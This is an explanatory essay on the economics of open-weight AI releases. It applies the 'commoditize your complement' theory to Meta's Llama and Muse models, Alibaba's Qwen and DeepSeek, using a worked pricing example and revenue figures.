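# The "commoditize your complement" reading of Chinese open-source AI releases

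## What it means to commoditize a complement

Commoditizing a complement is a business strategy in which a company makes a product cheap and available from many sellers because customers need that product to use what the company sells. Economists and software writers have used the idea since the late 1990s to explain why for-profit companies give valuable work away. Commentators later applied it to artificial intelligence, first to Meta's Llama models and then to the free models of Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

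A capable AI model is expensive to make, so a developer's decision to give one away needs explaining. To train a model, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through thousands of specialised chips, which adjust billions of internal numbers (the parameters, or weights) until the model's answers are good. The developer of a *closed model* keeps these parameters private, and customers can use the model only through the developer's products or paid interface. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone may download and run. News reports often call such models "open source", though developers usually withhold the training data and code. A single company can offer both kinds. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) points out that OpenAI kept its flagship models proprietary while adding an open-weight family called gpt-oss.

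Running a trained model to produce answers, known as *inference*, uses computing power each time, so anyone who downloads free weights still has to own or rent suitable chips. A finished AI service therefore has several *layers*: chips, cloud computing (computers that customers rent over the internet), models, and the applications people use. A company that gives its model away can still charge at another layer, for instance by hosting the model for customers who would rather not run it themselves, though anyone else can do the same.

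### Spolsky's argument

Joel Spolsky, a programmer and former Microsoft product manager, gave the strategy its usual name in *Strategy Letter V* (2002), an essay on his blog, Joel on Software. He was trying to explain why large public companies paid teams of programmers to write free software. He starts with two textbook terms. A *substitute* is something people buy instead of another product. When beef gets more expensive, for example, people buy more chicken. A *complement* is something people buy together with another product, so when the price of one falls, demand for the other rises. If flights to Miami get cheaper, more people fly there and book hotel rooms.

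A company therefore gains when the price of its complements drops. Spolsky calls the lowest sustainable price the commodity price, which arises when many competitors offer goods that buyers cannot tell apart. No seller can then charge more than the rest, and the price falls towards the cost of supply. To *commoditize* a product is to create these conditions, and Spolsky's rule is that smart companies try to do this to their products' complements.

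Microsoft is his main example. When IBM licensed the operating system for its personal computer from Microsoft, Microsoft made sure the licence was not exclusive, so it could sell the same system to Compaq and hundreds of other firms making IBM-compatible machines. Competition among those firms left hardly any profit in making PCs, but every PC they sold needed an operating system. IBM had helped this along by publishing the technical details of its machine. It wanted other companies to make cheap add-in cards and drives, which are complements of the PC, but clone makers used the same documents to copy the PC itself.

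Two decades later IBM was the one to benefit. It was turning into a consulting company, and consulting is a complement of enterprise software, the large programs on which businesses run. Clients need just as much help with enterprise software when it is free, so IBM funded free software. *The Economics of Technology Sharing* (Lerner and Tirole, 2004) cites a report that IBM spent over $1 billion on open-source projects in 2001 alone.

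Spolsky's warning case is Sun Microsystems, which made its money on hardware. Sun supported free office and desktop software, which fits the rule because software is a complement of servers; Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes (2009) describe Sun's business this way. But Sun also promoted Java, a system for writing programs that run unchanged on any manufacturer's machine, which gave buyers less reason to pay extra for a Sun computer. Sun was therefore pushing down the prices of both software and hardware, and it had nothing else to sell. Spolsky considers the objection that Sun was aiming at Microsoft's operating system, not at hardware, but answers that the collateral damage was still heavy.

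Netscape is an awkward case for the theory, as Spolsky partly admits. It made an early web browser and released the source code in 1998. Spolsky argues that browsers are a complement of web servers, which Netscape also sold, so cheaper browsers meant more server sales. But Microsoft's browser was already free, which left little price to cut. Spolsky also concedes that his argument is "shaky" because Netscape's managers probably had no such plan. He thinks they more likely went along with their developers' scheme, which happened to suit the company. Netscape's press release, as quoted in the *Eric Raymond Interview*, gave the aim as harnessing "the creative power of thousands of programmers", a motive Spolsky dismisses in his essay as a myth. So a release can fit the strategy without anybody having intended it. For AI models too, evidence that a company benefits from giving something away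 is weak evidence about why it did so.

### Holding one layer

Gwern Branwen's *Laws of Tech* (2018) generalised the pattern. It describes most products as stacks of layers, each necessary but none sufficient. A smartphone needs a radio, an operating system, apps and websites worth visiting. The customer pays for the whole stack, and how the makers of the layers split the money isn't fixed in advance. One company can try to own every layer, but that takes a lot of capital and exposes it to nimbler specialists at each one. Alternatively, it can hold one layer and foster enough competition in the others that no rival can control a chokepoint there. Prices in those layers fall to cost, the finished product becomes cheaper, more people buy it, and most of the gain goes to the one layer where competition is still weak. Gwern compares the ideal position to that of an arms dealer selling to all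 sides. The drawback, Gwern adds in a note, is that suppliers with no profits cannot pay for new technology, and Apple has apparently had to lend its hardware makers money to get the components it wants.

Gwern thinks it likely that Spolsky took the idea from *Information Rules* (1999), a book on the economics of technology by Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian. The two economists' other work also supports an early date for the idea. In *Standards wars*, lecture slides for a Berkeley course, Varian (1998) advised the winners of such wars to commoditize complementary products, and gave Intel as the example. In *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, Varian (2001) listed five ways a company can lower the price of a complement: buy the firm that makes it, share revenue with that firm, agree with it that both will cut prices, help it lower its costs, or increase competition in its market.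 Only the last is commoditizing, and it is by far the least friendly. Shapiro (1999), in *Competition Policy in the Information Economy*, calls the makers of complements "partners" rather than competitors, but a company that commoditizes its complement wants its partners to earn as little as possible. In his slides for *Innovation, Components, and Complements*, Varian (2003) wrote that each firm wants the other's product to be standardized and its own to be proprietary.

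Gwern's essay later applies the theory to AI. As the theory predicts, Google, Facebook (now Meta) and Nvidia, which sell advertising or hardware, release many datasets and trained models, including Facebook's LLaMA, while OpenAI, which sells the use of its models, releases less. The essay's AI counterpart to Sun is Stability AI, which paid for the image generator Stable Diffusion and published its weights. By Gwern's account, Stability commoditized itself, because few customers wanted its hosting or customisation service and the gains went to specialised competitors, cut-rate cloud providers, hobbyists and model-sharing sites. Gwern discusses no Chinese AI lab, so reading Alibaba's or DeepSeek's releases this way extends the essay to companies it does not cover.

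### A worked example

When two products are used together, much depends on who sells each one, as an invented example can show. It follows the French economist Augustin Cournot, who in 1838 studied a copper monopolist and a zinc monopolist supplying brass makers, a case Varian retells. Suppose buyers need one unit of model use with each unit of cloud computing, and the number of pairs they buy is 100 minus the combined price. A unit of cloud computing costs 20 to supply. The model is already trained, so another unit of its use costs nothing.

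Suppose one company controls the model and another controls the cloud. If the model's price is *m* and the cloud's is *c*, the model company earns *m*(100 − *m* − *c*), which is highest when *m* = (100 − *c*)/2. The cloud company earns (*c* − 20)(100 − *m* − *c*), which is highest when *c* = (120 − *m*)/2. Both conditions hold only at *m* = 26.67 and *c* = 46.67. Buyers then pay 73.33 for the pair and buy 26.67 units, and each company makes about 711. Both prices are too high even for the sellers' own good, because neither company considers the sales the other loses when it sets a higher price.

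| Market | Model price | Cloud price | Units sold | Model profit | Cloud profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate monopolists | 26.67 | 46.67 | 26.67 | 711 | 711 |
| Free model, one cloud | 0 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 1,600 |
| Free model, many clouds | 0 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Paid model, many clouds | 40 | 20 | 40 | 1,600 | 0 |
| One company sells both | 60 for the pair | (included) | 40 | 1,600 in all | (included) |

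If the model becomes free, the cloud monopolist raises its price to 60, sells 40 units and earns 1,600. Buyers also gain, since the pair now costs them 60. The cloud company gains 889, so it would be worth spending up to that amount to make a free model available, even by training one and giving it away. This illustrates Spolsky's rule. The fourth row shows the reverse case, where a company that sells models would like cloud computing to be the commodity.

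The gain depends on there being only one cloud. Anybody with suitable computers can host an open-weight model, and if many clouds compete, the price of cloud computing falls to its cost of 20. Buyers then take 80 units, three times as many as at the start, and nobody makes a profit. Real cloud markets lie somewhere between these two rows. In either case, a *model-only lab*, a company whose main product is its models and which has no cloud or hardware business, gives up its profit of 711 and gets nothing back if it publishes its weights. This is roughly what happened to Stability AI.

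In the last row, a *full-stack company*, one that sells several layers, offers the model and the cloud as a package and earns 1,600 without publishing anything. The lone cloud company earns the same amount when the model is free. Publishing the weights would add nothing to the full-stack company's earnings and would let other clouds compete them away. The theory therefore explains why a cloud company wants models to be cheap, but not why it would give its own model to rival clouds.

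One possible reason to publish a model is to get help from outside developers. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) treats the decision as a trade-off between faster technical progress and immediate revenue. It concludes that a firm is most likely to publish when it owns a significant but not excessive share of the applications that work with the model. A small firm needs the revenue now, and a dominant one has enough resources of its own that outside contributions hardly matter. Another possible reason is to gain the trust of customers, who may hesitate to adopt a cheap product if they suspect that the price will rise once they depend on it. Varian describes how Microsoft submitted its programming language C# to an independent standards body after realising that programmers would not commit to a language Microsoft alone controlled. Publishing weights offers similar but stronger reassurance, because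 the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### Two strategies that look the same

A company may also give a product away to weaken a rival that depends on selling it, even if the company sells no complement. Microsoft's free browser had this effect. Gwern quotes Jon Mittelhauser, a co-founder of Netscape, recalling that businesses had been paying for Netscape's browser and that the revenue collapsed when Microsoft gave its own away. The open-source advocate Eric Raymond, in an essay published by O'Reilly, described Netscape as "targeted for destruction by Microsoft". In the worked example, a free model wipes out the model company's 711 whether or not the giver owns a cloud. The accusation that Chinese AI developers are *dumping* models refers to this strategy. In trade law, dumping means selling abroad below cost or below the home price, but in this debate it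 means pricing models low to drive out rivals, chiefly the *frontier labs*, the developers of the most capable models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google).

Fear of a supplier can produce the same behaviour. Raymond, in *Open Source as a Strategic Weapon* (1999), argues that stopping a competitor from getting a choke hold on a technology often matters more than controlling it oneself. Economists call the danger hold-up, meaning that the maker of a critical part can raise its price once a customer has no alternative. One remedy Varian lists is second sourcing, which means keeping another supplier available. Gwern thinks technology companies pay for RISC-V, a free chip design, to limit what the established chip designers can charge. This is a kind of insurance, which can be worth having even if the price of chips never moves and the companies sell no more of anything. Spolsky gives a similar explanation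 for Netscape, which he says had to keep Microsoft, with its free browser, from gaining a complete monopoly.

A single release can have several motives. In the 1980s the computer maker DEC funded the X Window System, free graphics software for workstations, while Sun was pushing a proprietary system. According to Raymond, DEC wanted to neutralise Sun's advantage in graphics and shift competition to hardware, where DEC was strong. Funding X hurt Sun, kept it from controlling a standard, and made a complement of DEC's machines cheaper. To attribute a release to the complement motive, one has to show that it brings the releaser money through something else it sells.

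### Three tests

The company releasing a model must also sell a complement, something that people want more of when models are cheap. Having another line of business is not enough, and a complement can become a substitute. Gwern writes that AI is a complement of Google's search advertising "right up until it's a substitute", because people who ask a model their questions may stop looking at search results and the advertisements beside them.

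A release can raise demand for the complementary product only if the free model changes what buyers would otherwise have paid or used. Where good free models are already plentiful, one more makes little difference. A price of zero does not guarantee adoption either. Spolsky counts setup and retraining time as part of the price, and says he kept his old browser, although he preferred the free one's features, because he was used to one keyboard shortcut.

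**Does the releaser capture that demand?** Lerner and Tirole expect companies to limit their spending on open-source projects because others share in the benefits without paying. With open weights, a competing cloud can offer the same model on the day of its release. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* notes that publicly reusable resources may also make it easier for customers to switch to a competing model later. In the worked example, this test alone determines whether the cloud company earns 1,600 or nothing. The relevant evidence is the share of a model's paid use that runs on the releaser's own cloud or inside its own products, which download counts don't show.

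## Meta's Llama, the first large AI case

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and earns nearly all its money from advertising. In February 2023 it released LLaMA, the first of a family of language models, to researchers only. Llama 2 followed that July and was free for most commercial uses too. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, which it considered competitive with the best closed models, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained why the company was giving it away in a letter titled "Open Source AI is the Path Forward".

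### Zuckerberg's 2024 letter

Zuckerberg started with the history of Unix. The large computer companies each developed their own closed version of the operating system, until Linux, a free alternative, became the standard. He expected AI to go the same way and predicted that Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry from 2025. He argued that developers would benefit because they could adapt the model, keep their data to themselves, and run the largest version for about half the cost of a closed model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

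Zuckerberg wrote in his letter that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so publishing Llama did not undercut its revenue as it would a closed lab's. He also did not want another company to have the same power over Meta's AI products that Apple has over iPhone apps. Apple controls what those apps may do and takes a cut of many sales inside them. *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason'* (Shibu, 2024) identified this experience with Apple as central to the letter. Zuckerberg expected outside developers to improve Llama with better tools and with chips tuned to run it. Meta had already benefited from publishing its server and data-centre designs through the Open Compute Project. Manufacturers standardised on the designs, which by his account saved Meta billions of dollars.

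The word "complement" does not appear in the letter. Open Compute is the closest match to Spolsky's pattern. Meta needs servers to run its apps, and publishing the designs made the manufacturers interchangeable, so they had to compete on price. Llama differs from the servers because Meta makes it rather than buying it. The parallel works better for the chips that run Llama, or for the models Meta would otherwise have had to rent from OpenAI or Google. The remark about not selling access fits the pattern only partly, because it explains why Meta loses little by giving a model away but not what it gains.

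The Apple passage fits the other aim, avoiding dependence on a supplier. But a company that has trained its own model already avoids that dependence and could keep the model private. Zuckerberg argued that if Meta were the only company using Llama, the tools around it would never develop, and it would fare no better than the closed versions of Unix. His case for publishing a model, rather than just owning one, therefore depends heavily on help from outside Meta.

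The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) reported that doubters believed Meta had come late to AI and wanted to open up the field with a powerful free model.

Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, had made the complement reading explicit a year before the letter, in a June 2023 article called "Meta Wants to Make AI 'Moatless'". A moat, in investors' language, is an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. If no company has one in models, the profits go to companies with an advantage elsewhere, such as Meta, whose social networks have billions of users. Gwern's essay treats Meta much the same way. Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, an analysis for the research firm Futurum, later put the argument in terms of costs. All the big labs have already paid for their training runs, so the relevant cost is what each gives up by publishing. Meta's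 rivals sell access to models, while Meta earns its money from advertising and hopes to add subscriptions and devices.

### Does advertising pass the three tests?

Meta's supposed complement is its apps and the advertising in them. Cheap models could plausibly raise demand for both by helping people make more posts and videos, advertisers produce more advertisements, and shops answer customers automatically on WhatsApp. Zuckerberg's letter does not rely on this argument. Cheap models could also reduce demand if people spend time with other companies' chatbots instead of on Instagram. Gwern sees a similar risk for Google's search business.

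Whether a free Llama changed what buyers paid or used depends on the year. It probably did in 2023, because few open models were as good. By July 2025, Meta had lost its open-weight lead to DeepSeek, which *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) called the company's "real wake-up call". When Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small open model, in August 2026, it compared it with Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, which developers could already download. Patience still expects Glimmer to push down prices for simple jobs such as sorting and summarising text, but not for the most demanding work.

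Meta has an advantage over a cloud company in capturing the gain, because its competitors can't copy a social network with billions of members as easily as they can host an open model. Any extra posting or advertising that free models caused would therefore go largely to companies like Meta. But the link between downloading a model and using Meta's apps is weak. As Patience points out, nobody who downloads a 30-billion-parameter model is acting as a WhatsApp user at that moment, and Meta's own assistant runs in Meta's data centres whatever happens to the published weights. Developers who run the model on their own machines also send Meta no usage records, which are valuable for training the next model. Patience does see a saving, because Meta doesn't pay for computing on a customer's hardware, but this only helps Meta if the customer would otherwise have used its servers.

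Llama's licence is a further clue to Meta's motives. From Llama 2 onwards, any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the version came out needed Meta's permission to use it, which Meta could refuse. This applied to only a handful of companies, such as Google, Apple and TikTok's owner ByteDance. The Llama 2 licence also barred all users from using the model's output to improve other large language models. Meta allowed this from Llama 3.1, but developers who published a model trained that way had to put "Llama" at the start of its name.

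The user threshold is what one would expect from a company protecting its own layer. Meta made the model cheap for almost everyone except the few companies big enough to compete with its apps. But the threshold also applied to large cloud companies, which counts against the theory. On an earnings call in July 2023, Zuckerberg said that companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google should pay Meta part of what they earned by reselling Llama, though he did not expect this to bring in much money soon. A company that only wanted models to be cheap would not charge the clouds that host them, but Meta was keeping open the possibility of earning money from the model itself.

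### Closed, then partly open again

The forecast that Llama would lead from 2025 was wrong. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and later admitted that it had used specialised, unreleased versions to raise its benchmark scores (Fortune, 2026). The public version performed less well. That summer, Meta reorganised its AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs. Zuckerberg also sounded more cautious about openness, writing that the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would require Meta to be careful about what it released (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*).

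The new unit's first model, Muse Spark, was closed. Meta's 8 April announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), offered it through Meta's app and website and in a private trial for selected developers, and gave no reason for withholding the weights. Zuckerberg did say elsewhere that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

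Meta then began to sell access to its models, a business Zuckerberg had described in 2024 as somebody else's. Even in 2025, he told the technology analyst Ben Thompson that a paid interface was "not necessarily a business that we're trying to build" (Stratechery, *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*). Meta priced Muse Spark 1.1 below most comparable models, and Zuckerberg complained that other labs had "very high margins". *Meta Sparks A Price War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Meta and Google can subsidise their models from advertising, while labs that depend on model sales cannot. Low prices put pressure on those labs much as free weights do, but Meta keeps control of the model and earns revenue from it.

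Meta released Muse Spark 1.2 on 5 August 2026, again as a closed model. DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* reports that developers could pay the standard price, or pay 12.5 times less for the text they sent in if they let Meta train future models on their prompts and the answers. Five days later, Meta changed course. It released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard licence with few conditions, and its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, promised an open-weight version of Muse Spark 1.2. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that this version was expected in a few weeks.

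On the same day, Zuckerberg published a long essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. His reasons for releasing open models had changed since 2024. He now argued mainly on political grounds that many people and companies should have powerful AI so that none of them can dominate, and that open models help prevent such concentration. He also wanted the United States and its allies to lead in open models, and asked Washington to ease restrictions on training data that he said held American labs back against foreign ones. He no longer argued that Meta doesn't sell access to models, and instead proposed free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want to pay for more computing power. On the timing, he said only that Meta would resume open releases now that its new unit was "up and running".

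Meta kept the promise on 15 October, a little over nine weeks later. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion parameters, available from seven outside hosting services on the first day. Meta's engineers confirmed in PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) that the new model builds on the August one, with extra training to make it harder to misuse when run without Meta's safeguards. The licence is more restrictive than Glimmer's, with "limited commercial terms" that allow many developers, though evidently not all, to use the model free of charge.

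| Date | Model | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Weights for researchers only |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Free weights, except for companies above 700 million monthly users |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Same threshold, looser rules on using its output |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| 5 August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed, with paid access |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Free weights, Apache 2.0 |
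| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Weights with limited commercial terms |

Muse Spark 1.2 was the most advanced model Meta had on the market when Wang made the promise, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. 'restrictions'*. By October it no longer was. Shortly before the weights came out, Meta launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. Wang explained that for security and performance reasons Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, as Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

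### Do followers open and leaders close?

Meta had its advertising business throughout these changes, so that business can't by itself explain why the company opened, closed and partly reopened its models. Meta's competitive position seems a better explanation. The company published Llama while it was trying to catch up, and Nolan reads the August reversal partly as an attempt to regain momentum. Patience thinks a change of strategy within five days looks like a response to something, and notes that Chinese open models had by then taken a large share of downloads.

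But Muse Spark doesn't fit the simple rule that followers open their models and leaders close them, because Meta closed it without being in the lead. *Life After Llama*, also from DeepLearning.AI, found that the model led some tests on health and images but fell short in coding and in carrying out tasks independently.

The revenue Meta could expect from each model better explains its release decisions. Meta had little prospect of selling access to Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, when Gemma and Qwen were already free. It gave up almost no revenue by publishing Glimmer, and it used the most permissive licence. Muse Spark Open was worth more and came with restrictions. Muse Wonder, the model Meta could hope to charge most for, stayed closed. A lagging company will often publish its models because customers won't pay much for them, but it may still hold back one it thinks it can sell.

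This means the complement reading explains less of the Llama case. Suppose Meta gains through its apps when models become cheaper, but loses whatever it could have earned by selling the model it gives away. In the Llama years that loss was close to zero, so even a tiny gain would have justified publishing, as would outside improvements or goodwill among developers. Llama's release is therefore weak evidence of how much cheap models help Meta's advertising. Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed in April 2026 and Muse Wonder closed in October is better evidence, because managers who expected free models to bring in a great deal of advertising would have had good reason to publish both. Safety concerns may also have influenced them, so this isn't proof that the gain is small. Money was also getting tighter. Meta had raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to at least $130 billion, and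 Patience reports that the cash left over after such spending fell 91% in the second quarter compared with a year earlier.

The fear of dependence has lasted better. An AI agent that works for its owner around the clock needs access to files, calendars and the screen, which Apple and Google grant to their own software but withhold from other companies' apps. Patience regards open weights as a way for Meta to reach computers where it can get that access. In October Meta tuned Muse Spark Open to run on a pair of Apple's desktop computers, a partnership that Thompson wrote came "to everyone's surprise" in Stratechery's *Meta AI*. Unlike iPhones, Macs let their owners install almost any software.

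## Alibaba and DeepSeek: one company with a complement and one without

Alibaba owns China's largest cloud business and develops Qwen, a family of mostly open-weight models. DeepSeek only develops models, and it has published the weights of all its main ones, while Alibaba long kept the weights of its best models private. If companies release models mainly to sell a complement such as cloud services, Alibaba should be the more open of the two.

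### Alibaba's argument

Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, has made the complement argument more plainly than Zuckerberg has. In June 2025 he said that Alibaba benefits from open source because "it will drive demand for AI", including demand for training and, later, a great deal of inference. Alibaba rents out the computers for both. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper for the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, quotes this remark and a later one that Tsai made at the World Government Summit in Dubai. In the later remark, he contrasted "pure-play model developers", who struggle to make money from open source, with full-stack companies such as Alibaba and Google.

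Alibaba therefore passes the first test, and its chairman names the complement as a reason for the releases. His statement is better evidence of motive than the fact that the company benefits, although any chairman has to give shareholders a commercial reason for free products. Rivalry with DeepSeek also mattered. Tsai has described how Alibaba's engineers cancelled their holidays after DeepSeek's breakthrough and slept at the office until they had a competitive model.

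Tsai's comparison with Google points to the weakness seen in the worked example. A full-stack company can earn as much by selling its model and its cloud together as by giving the model away. Google has both, and it keeps its most capable models closed.

### Downloads and cloud revenue

Kotasthane and colleagues report that developers have downloaded Qwen models more than a billion times and made over 200,000 derivative models, which are versions trained further or otherwise adapted. About 40% of new derivatives of language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, are based on Qwen.

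Alibaba's cloud has grown quickly over the same period. Its revenue rose 34% year on year in the September 2025 quarter (Alibaba, 2025) and 45% in the June 2026 quarter (Alibaba, 2026). Growth reached 53% in the September 2026 quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Alibaba Cloud Revenue Jumps 53% as Spending Deepens Cash Outflow* (2026). These rates aren't fully comparable, because Alibaba merged the cloud with its chip unit, T-Head, during the June 2026 quarter. It also grouped its model labs with the Qwen apps. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026), published by Tencent News, shows where Alibaba made and lost money in the September 2026 quarter.

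| September quarter, 2026 | Revenue (billion yuan) | Growth over a year | Adjusted operating result (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and chips | 61.0 | 53% | 8.8 profit |
| Model labs and Qwen apps | 4.4 | 51% | 10.5 loss |

This is roughly what one would expect of a company that develops models to sell computing. Alibaba attributes the increase in its loss to heavier investment in AI and to the cost of inference for the Qwen app. It would have both expenses even if it released no models openly, so the loss is not the cost of giving models away.

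Kotasthane and colleagues write that developers building on free Qwen models drove a significant part of Alibaba's cloud growth in late 2025. The revenue figures can't establish this, because a cloud company earns the same rent whichever model its customers run. 饶 reports that Alibaba attributes the latest growth partly to AI labs that train and run models on its computers, and partly to carmakers, financial firms and biotechnology companies. A lab training its own model may have no use for Qwen. AI-related products also made up only 29% of the cloud's revenue, or 17.9 billion yuan.

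The timing also doesn't show whether giving models away increased Alibaba's AI revenue. That revenue has more than doubled year on year for thirteen quarters in a row, starting in the quarter to September 2023. Alibaba published its first Qwen weights that quarter, but companies everywhere were then starting to buy AI services after the success of ChatGPT. Better evidence would be a comparison of Alibaba's cloud with similar ones that gave no models away, or figures on how many paying customers had first used Qwen for free.

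Nobody outside Alibaba can say how much Qwen use runs on Alibaba's cloud, and Alibaba can know only part of the answer. Kevin Xu writes in Interconnect's *No Business Model* that open models are spreading in ways that are "impossible to trace and track". Qwen's standard open-source licence lets any company host the models without paying Alibaba, or run them on its own machines. Large American clouds already sell Chinese models this way. Constellation Research's *DeepSeek's real legacy* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in early 2025 that DeepSeek was among the new choices on Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service.

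But Alibaba doesn't need all of this business to gain. A company with a third of a cloud market would collect about a third of any extra spending there, even if Qwen users had no preference for it. To collect more, it would need customers who find it hard to leave. Kotasthane and colleagues think Alibaba doesn't have enough such customers yet, and they warn against treating derivative models or cloud growth as proof that it does.

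### The closed flagships and Qwen3.8-Max

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, explains the link between models and cloud differently from Tsai. According to The National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth*, he said in March 2026 that offering stronger models as a service makes Alibaba's other products more "attractive and compelling". That is a reason to own a good model, and perhaps to keep it exclusive.

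For a long time Alibaba followed Wu's argument for its flagship Max models, which it kept closed, and Tsai's for its smaller models, many of which it gave away. In April 2026 customers could therefore use its flagships only through Alibaba. That summer it announced a change. On 20 July it previewed Qwen3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters that it ranked second only to Anthropic's Fable 5. Constantin (2026), in *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world’s No.2 AI model*, noted that Alibaba had so far shown neither test results nor weights. According to 于 (2026), in *阿里Qwen3.8-Max模型发布*, Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max as a paid service on 3 August and said it would release the weights the next week, which would make it the first open Max model.

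That announcement is evidence of a planned release, not a completed one. Alibaba also kept improving the model it was selling. By 2 September it had a version with extra training for coding and office work (TechNode, *Alibaba upgrades Qwen3.8-Max with a new 0902 snapshot*, 2026). Anyone running the August weights would soon fall behind unless Alibaba published each update. Later that month it introduced another flagship, Qwen4-Max. 程 (2026), in *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期*, gives the model's size and says it is better at coding and at acting as an agent, but does not mention open weights.

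The promise fits the complement reading better than most of Alibaba's earlier releases do. Alibaba earns no rent when someone runs a small Qwen model on a laptop, but most customers would have to rent machines to run this model. Its 2.4 trillion parameters take up 2.4 terabytes of memory at one byte each, far more than an ordinary office computer has. In the same month, Alibaba began renting out a system built on its own T-Head chips that can run models of more than two trillion parameters.

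But Alibaba already had its cloud when it was keeping the Max models closed, so the cloud alone can't explain why it changed course in August. Competition may explain the change. By mid-July Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, had released Kimi K3, which came close to Fable 5 on important coding tests. Alibaba would have found it harder to charge a high price for a closed Qwen model with Kimi K3 available, so it had less to lose by opening its own. This resembles Meta's choices about which models to publish, except that Alibaba sells a product that users of the free model plainly need.

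### Why DeepSeek says it publishes

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses computer models to trade shares. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, failed to interest venture capitalists in 2023, according to Xu, and paid for the research from the fund's earnings, which exceeded $700 million in 2025. The fund is not a complement, since cheaper language models don't lead people to invest in it. Liang said in 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) that the language models were "not directly related to quants or finance".

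In a July 2024 Chinese interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, the interviewer asked Liang how DeepSeek could protect itself if it gave its inventions away. Liang answered that closed technology offers only temporary protection, since even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up, and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was a team that keeps learning. He said openness helps attract researchers, who take satisfaction in seeing others build on their work, and earns the company respect. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one".

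Liang also said that publishing costs DeepSeek nothing. The act of publishing is free, but DeepSeek loses sales when customers use its models through other hosts. DeepSeek cared little about those sales at the time. It priced its models slightly above cost, which set off a price war among China's technology companies, and Liang said that "providing cloud services isn't our main goal". He hoped other companies would build products on DeepSeek's models so that DeepSeek would not need to. A company following Gwern's advice would try to control the layer that earns the profits, but Liang was content to leave the applications to others and give away the model too.

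DeepSeek's later conduct supports his account, even though an interview that potential recruits will read is a natural place to sound idealistic. In January 2025 the company released R1, a model that works through problems step by step, under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. After R1 made it famous, DeepSeek could have tried to charge for exclusive access to its next models, but it has continued to publish them.

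### What Thompson's "DeepSeek FAQ" argued

On 27 January 2025, as R1 was unsettling the stock market, Ben Thompson published "DeepSeek FAQ" on Stratechery. To the question of why China is open-sourcing its model, Thompson replies that DeepSeek is the one doing so, and quotes Liang on talent and on how briefly closed-source advantages last. He adds his own commercial argument that if models are commodities, a company stands out in the long run by having lower costs than its competitors, and that DeepSeek had achieved low costs.

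In this argument, DeepSeek would make its money on the model itself, not on a complement, as the cheapest supplier of something many companies can offer. The FAQ attributes no complement strategy to DeepSeek, and says only that models "certainly" look like becoming commodities. That can happen without anyone planning it, if enough labs learn to make similar models. Thompson made the same point about costs in July 2026, in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*.

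Thompson does bring up complements in the FAQ when he considers who gains. He expects consumers and businesses to benefit most. Among the large technology companies he puts Meta first, because cheap inference would help every part of its business. Microsoft could serve its customers for less. Amazon, which had largely failed to make a good model of its own, could now sell other people's models. Apple's computers have enough memory to run models at home. Google would probably be worse off, because of the threat to its search business. He says Anthropic was probably "the biggest loser of the weekend" because it relied on selling access to its models.

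On this account, DeepSeek paid to develop something that helps Meta, Amazon and Apple sell what they already sell. Those three companies would have had a complement motive for releasing R1, but DeepSeek was the one that made it. The FAQ is good evidence about who benefits from cheap models, but it doesn't explain why DeepSeek provides them.

### Has DeepSeek acquired a complement since?

DeepSeek has one modest complement, the paid service that hosts its models. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* examines leaked minutes of a July 2026 meeting at which Liang told investors that business customers were the largest source of revenue. He apparently put this year's income from them in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Other hosts can undercut DeepSeek, as they did Stability AI, but the low costs that Thompson pointed to protect it. In February 2025 DeepSeek calculated that the service brought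 in $562,027 a day, with a profit equal to 545% of its costs.

Consumer products have not become a second complement for DeepSeek. Liang told the investors that the company had considered closing its chatbot the year before and kept it running because its users were so loyal.

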